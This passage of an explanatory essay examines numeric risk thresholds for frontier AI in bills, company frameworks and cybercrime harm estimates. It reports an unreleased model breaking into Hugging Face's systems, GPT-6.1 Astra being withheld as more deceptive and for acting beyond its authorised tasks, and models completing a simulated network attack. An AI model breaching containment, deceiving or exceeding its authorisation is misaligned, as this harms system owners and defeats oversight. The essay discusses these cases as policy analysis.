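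Mowshowitz regards the numbers as an old compromise that events have made outdated. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so a rule based on those numbers would not have required a report, although any reasonable person would want one. This is a strong objection to using a casualty limit for reports, which take little effort and are most useful before anyone has died. Anthropic's draft partly answers the objection, since Cimino says that developers would have to report any case in which a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, however little harm it does.

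A halt takes benefits away from everyone who uses the model, so there is a better case for a high limit. Even so, with a limit of 50 imminent casualties, the Commerce Department could not seek a halt under the bill if it expected a model to enable a cyberattack that would kill 30 people.

They also disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake. Cimino compares the power to halt a model with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and wants a court to apply a meaningful standard before any halt because a government could abuse the power. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, for which we can weigh harms against benefits, whereas a mistake with the most advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government halt a model at once and let the company challenge the order afterwards.

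In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the draft bill "astonishingly bad", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Bullock points out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker shutdown powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly.

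Anthropic had earlier considered a halt that requires no casualty forecast. The options in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) include letting an agency seek to bar a company from deploying further models if the company had not completed a required risk report, or if its outside evaluator had too little time or access. An agency can check for such failures much more easily than it can show that 51 people are in imminent danger.

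### Severe harm in company frameworks

OpenAI defines severe harm differently in two documents. Its main policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that other safeguards deal with lesser harms. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, severe harm includes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from one incident. Five hundred deaths from a single attack would meet the second definition but not the first.

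OpenAI's newer wording also differs from the California law it follows, which counts people who are killed or seriously injured, because OpenAI's figure mentions only fatalities. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm, not as a complete definition.

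OpenAI decides whether to release a model based on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than on either number. It imagines how a model could contribute to severe harm, works out which abilities the model would need, and then tests for those abilities. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

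The *Frontier Governance Framework* turns much the same descriptions into numbered tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It does not yet have tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

In September 2026 a model crossed a Critical threshold for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. These capabilities were enough to require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI did not have to predict how many people an attack would kill.

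The thresholds are changing. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or crossing limits that largely date from 2023 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, 2026). By November the company had added safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Each review assesses whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. Because this is a judgement about safeguards, two models with identical capabilities could get different results.

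Other companies' definitions vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, compares the policies of 12 developers. xAI's policy has a numerical limit for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", but does not define severe harm. Anthropic also relies on capability thresholds. One of its tests for safeguards is whether people could use a model to obtain information that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm".

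| Policy | People | Damage | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
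| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | No number | No number | None |

The values in the last column vary by a factor of ten, and by at least a factor of two even between policies with the same dollar limit or the same author. Because each policy joins its limits with "or", no company has to defend the price they imply.

Meta's policy sets no numerical threshold. The catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent include widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, a harm that numerical rules tend to miss. The policy doesn't require proof that the losses came from one incident, but someone still has to decide when damage is widespread.

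### How clearly do companies state the risk they accept?

Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. On these criteria, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Across all 65 criteria, the median score was 18% and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

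No company combined severity with probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm received little credit because it does not state how likely thousands of deaths would have to be before the company refused to go ahead. A company that accepts a 1-in-100 chance of severe harm could use the same definition as one that accepts a 1-in-a-million chance. No company described a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost none referred to outside guidance or public opinion.

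These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, one of the 12 companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is newer than the study, goes somewhat further. The company now says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it still gives no figure for an acceptable probability.

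The missing figure matters even for a company that relies on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommended using limits on risk to choose those thresholds. To do that, a company needs some idea of what chance of severe harm is too high, so that it can judge how capable a model can be before reaching it. Otherwise it may set the threshold wherever its current safeguards happen to be adequate.

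Some thresholds can also depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards by how much risk the company adds to what rivals have already created. Anthropic's policy said that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. Each company's contribution may indeed be small, but if several companies reason this way, they can all lower their safeguards, and the total risk may end up well above what any of them would have accepted at the start.

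### Lines drawn by conduct

Some proposals ban a kind of conduct outright instead of setting a casualty threshold. Campaigners for AI "red lines", for example, have asked governments to ban AI control over nuclear launches. The EU's AI Act already prohibits certain practices regardless of how many people they injure. These include some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result.

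AI companies have begun to propose similar limits for their own research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems without human direction) until it can be done safely. By December 2026 the company had also proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises this plan, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

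Once a rule about conduct is in force, applying it doesn't require comparing people's welfare. The rule also applies before anyone is hurt, which is important if the feared outcome is an irreversible loss of control, and it covers new dangers for which there are no records to use in estimating deaths. The comparison is made earlier, when somebody decides that the conduct is bad enough to ban despite its benefits. That decision is easy for nuclear launches, because the potential harm is enormous and the benefit of leaving humans out is small. It is harder for self-improving AI, which might speed up medical research as well as create new dangers.

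OpenAI's version rules out self-improvement only "until it can be done safely," which brings back the original problem because someone must decide how much risk is compatible with safety. A flat prohibition would be clearer, but it would also forbid harmless cases, and governments would need to define where ordinary automated research ends and self-improvement begins.

The invented health service crosses none of these lines, because giving medical advice is not a forbidden kind of conduct. California's limit does not apply to it for the same reason, and also because its victims die one at a time. To limit those deaths, a regulator would need a rule that counts them over a set period, such as a maximum of ten per service per year, and a way to estimate the number in advance.

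## From a written threshold to a release decision

Suppose a regulator does limit each health service to ten deaths a year. The company can't count future deaths, so before release it has to turn the limit into something it can test. Koessler and colleagues describe how developers of the most advanced AI models could do this.

### From a risk limit to a test

First, somebody sets a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes the ways an AI system could lead to that harm. They use it to work out which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the capability thresholds, and the company bases its decisions mainly on tests for them.

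The same steps work for the invented health service, although the company would test for errors instead of dangerous abilities. Suppose that under the full release, users describe a million emergencies a year, the service understates the urgency of 0.2% of them, and 1% of the users it misleads die as a result. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 20

The company has to halve the error rate to 0.1% to meet the limit of ten. It can check the error rate with written patient descriptions before anyone uses the service.

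Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a proxy for it. A model that could help an attacker does little harm if attackers can't get access to it. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm is, which can make the thresholds too strict. The amount of computation used to train a model is an even rougher proxy. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination, as the EU does with models trained using more than 10²⁵ operations.

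They also leave companies room for judgement. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because the risk estimate seems unreliable. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it would also let a company keep almost any threshold it liked.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on capabilities, risk estimates or something else, and most of the leading companies have used capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A company can judge that a risk is plausible without deciding what probability would be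 too high. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice requires. Companies have therefore widely adopted capability thresholds without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version that pairs every capability threshold with a threshold for safeguards. The minimum standard for the safeguards follows from the risk a company will accept and the capability it is dealing with. If the health service's error rate stayed at 0.2%, for example, the company could also meet the limit with a safeguard that caught half of the errors before they reached users.

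### Estimating the harm from cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues try to put numbers on these steps. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without help from an AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this total among ten kinds of attack. For the most common kind, which requires little skill, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, or $19.2 billion. Over all ten kinds, the model adds $67.9 billion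 a year.

For comparison, they use the $1 billion figure from California's law. To stay below it, a company would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public access would cause. The table shows their estimates for different ways of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with freedom to copy and alter it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
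| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The company's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements of how well vetting or filters work. To get their result for vetted users, they assume that vetting cuts the harm from the least skilled attackers by a factor of 1,000. If four times as much harm got past the vetting, the total would be about $1.3 billion, over the limit. They also acknowledge that the law's $1 billion refers to property damage from a single incident, whereas their totals cover a whole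 year and consist mostly of small crimes.

The paper's capability threshold doesn't come from the calculation either. The paper proposes that a company should have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, even once, within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. But by the paper's figures, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of the harm comes from crimes that need little skill. A limit of $1 billion would therefore have ruled out public access to much weaker models. The paper bases the threshold on the fact that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and says the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

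A shared threshold of this kind would at least treat companies alike. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger result did not trigger any requirements under that policy.

Biological attacks are among the harms that companies most want to prevent, but Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin for the method to give a figure. Researchers can use records of cyberattacks to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can offer structured guesses, but nobody can check them against outcomes. There is also no test that covers the whole process, remains difficult for current models and has been validated by outsiders.

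For AI that speeds up AI research, they set the threshold at five times the earlier rate of progress for at least three months, and they don't try to estimate harm. By their measure, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

### What a dollar total assumes about people

Counting the people who fall below a severity line requires only one shared point on everyone's scale, but adding up dollar losses requires much more. In the cybercrime estimate, AI adds 1.92 million successful low-skill attacks that cost $10,000 each, and 3,000 successful attacks on large organisations that cost $4 million each. Adding these losses together treats 400 of the small ones as equal to one of the large ones, whoever bears them.

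A $10,000 loss may ruin one household but only annoy a richer one. Suppose two models each add $900 million a year in losses. The first model's victims have median incomes, and the second's have a quarter of the median. Both models are under a limit of $1 billion. If we weight losses by income with an ε of 1, each dollar lost by the second model's victims counts as four, so its total rises to $3.6 billion and it fails.

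Deaths are even harder to include. Anterola and colleagues would measure biological harm in casualties, to avoid a disputable conversion into dollars. This is reasonable, but it gives up an advantage that Koessler and colleagues see in risk thresholds, that a common unit makes it possible to be equally strict about different dangers. At the US Department of Transportation's value for a statistical life, a $1 billion limit on cybercrime is equivalent to about 70 deaths, so it is less strict than a limit of 50 deaths from biological attacks. Someone who thinks that no number of small thefts is as bad as a death would reject that comparison, whatever dollar value is put on a life.

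### Can anyone trust the estimates?

The most common objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. In the cybercrime model, for example, Anterola and colleagues get two very different estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a company's network succeeds. The simulated attack gives 60%, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%.

Some decisions stay the same despite this much uncertainty. Public access adds far more than $1 billion whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, just as the restricted health service was best for every value of k from 0.5 to 1.5. For closer decisions, a company can leave a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code requires the margin to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.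 In the health example, if as many as 3% of misled users might die instead of 1%, the error rate would have to be 0.033% instead of 0.1%.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins and argues for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", since waiting for precise estimates could mean acting only after a disaster. That is a good reason to set a limit now, but it doesn't establish how large the margin should be for biological weapons, where nobody knows how wrong the estimates are.

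A company also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting a limit in advance prevents it from deciding afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues admit, this increases the pressure to lower the estimate. Suppose the health company argues that only 0.5% of misled users will die. Its estimate of deaths under the full release falls from 20 to 10, and the service passes without any improvement. The company can test the error rate before release, but not the share of misled users who will die.

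They suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different assessors estimate different stages of a path to harm. Dividing the stages among assessors makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but does less against a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each set their figure 20% too low, the product of the five figures will be about two thirds too low.

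Written safety arguments face the same pressure. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They object that AI safety cases concentrate on testing a finished model. Aerospace engineers make a system safe through design choices, and tests before release are only one part of the safety argument. Starting the safety case earlier would help, because it is easier for a company to change a design than to abandon a product it has built.

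### Benefits forgone and abrupt lines

A fixed limit on deaths ignores the benefits of a release. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators should consider benefits when they set the limit, and can then ignore them when they apply it. Maritime regulators, for example, used company revenue to measure benefit. They calculated aviation's revenue per death and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it misses many of the benefits of scientific discoveries.

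We could apply the same approach to the release decision. If a regulator allowed one death for every 40 healthy life-years gained, the full release would be allowed up to 25 deaths and the restricted release up to 15, so both would pass. At one death for every 80 life-years, the full release would be allowed only 12 and would fail, while the restricted release would be allowed seven and would still pass. But the first ratio is just the plain sum, and the second is the critic's version of it, in which a year lost to death counts double. A limit that rises with the benefits needs an exchange rate between small gains and deaths. A fixed limit doesn't, but it will sometimes block a very beneficial release.

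Some benefits also reduce the harm that the limit is meant to control. AI helps defenders find and fix security flaws, which Anterola and colleagues leave out of their main estimate. The total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion if better defences prevented half of the added low-skill crime, and to $18.25 billion if they prevented all of it.

Another objection is that a small difference near the threshold can have a large effect. Under a limit of ten deaths, 11 are unacceptable, although the two outcomes are almost equally bad. Chance can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with a 5% chance of completing the simulated attack has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100, so the result depends on the number of attempts as well as the model.

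Anterola and colleagues would apply the threshold only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the matter. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A regulator could instead require several successes in a fixed number of attempts.

Making the consequences gradual also helps. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a lower threshold could require a company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, with a ban only at a higher threshold. The consequences still jump at each threshold, but a mistake at the lower one is much less serious.

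### Splitting one risk into several

A company with 100 health services could keep each one within a limit of ten deaths a year and still cause 1,000 deaths a year in total. The same problem arises when a single product has several separate limits. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators replaced these limits in 2016 with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together.

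| Risks from debris, gas and blast, per million | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 90 | Pass | Pass |
| 50, 10, 10 | 70 | Fail | Pass |
| 60, 30, 30 | 120 | Fail | Fail |

Under the old limits, the second launch failed even though it was safer overall than the first. The third launch could have passed if somebody had split debris into two hazards, each with a risk of 30 and its own limit of 30. Under the single limit, relabelling the hazards makes no difference.

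AI companies mostly judge the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control separately. Ziosi and colleagues find no established way to combine the results, and no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. All three rocket hazards kill and injure people, so their risks are easy to add up. AI may also cause discrimination, financial loss and a decline in public trust, and we would have to weight these harms to include them in one total. A regulator could still set a single limit on deaths, covering all causes and all of a company's products, and divide it among them.

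An increase in risk can also be spread over several releases when companies judge each model by how much it adds to the existing risk. If each release may add 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases can all pass and still raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. Companies can avoid it by comparing every model with the same fixed starting point. For its biological and chemical weapons threshold, for instance, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021.

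### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it judged the model on whether it kept to its authorised tasks and reported its work accurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

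OpenAI could apply this rule, like other rules about conduct, without comparing anyone's welfare, by running the same tests on two models and seeing which did worse. But this comparison can't show that the earlier model was safe enough. Models with equal scores can also pose different risks. A model that exceeds its instructions in one of every 10,000 tasks will do so 100 times in a million tasks and 1,000 times in ten million, and each case may do more damage if the model has access to more systems.

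Capability thresholds have had a different effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks as one of two signs of growing risk, and describes stronger safeguards in response. When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI must judge whether its safeguards are adequate, but the threshold does not determine the answer. According to OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

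### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set risk thresholds, because the harm falls largely on people outside the company and regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to protect them. Campos and colleagues agree and want a democratically legitimate process. They point out that US aviation regulators, not airlines or manufacturers, decided that failures that prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies currently set their own risk tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

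Regulators could set the limit, which is mostly a value judgement, and leave companies to work out which capabilities and safeguards would meet it, which is mostly a technical question. Even the technical work requires cooperation, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and weak points in a country's defences.

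Official limits can be arbitrary too. Regulators often copy limits from other industries, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. California's limit of 50 people came from legislative bargaining. Raman and colleagues recommend deliberation among companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups, which would bring in more views. But whoever picks the participants can influence the result, as with a jury that must agree on welfare comparisons.

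National regulators also can't represent everyone at risk. A model released in California may harm people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote on California's limit. Even if several countries agreed on a limit, someone would still have to enforce it, and Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can enforce a shared minimum on all the companies.

A legitimate regulator would be no better than the company at knowing exactly how many minutes of health make up for a death. When the evidence leaves a range of answers, as it does if the only options are a full release and no release, somebody has to choose. The people who would bear the risk, or representatives they can vote out, have a better claim to make that choice than a company that would profit from the release.
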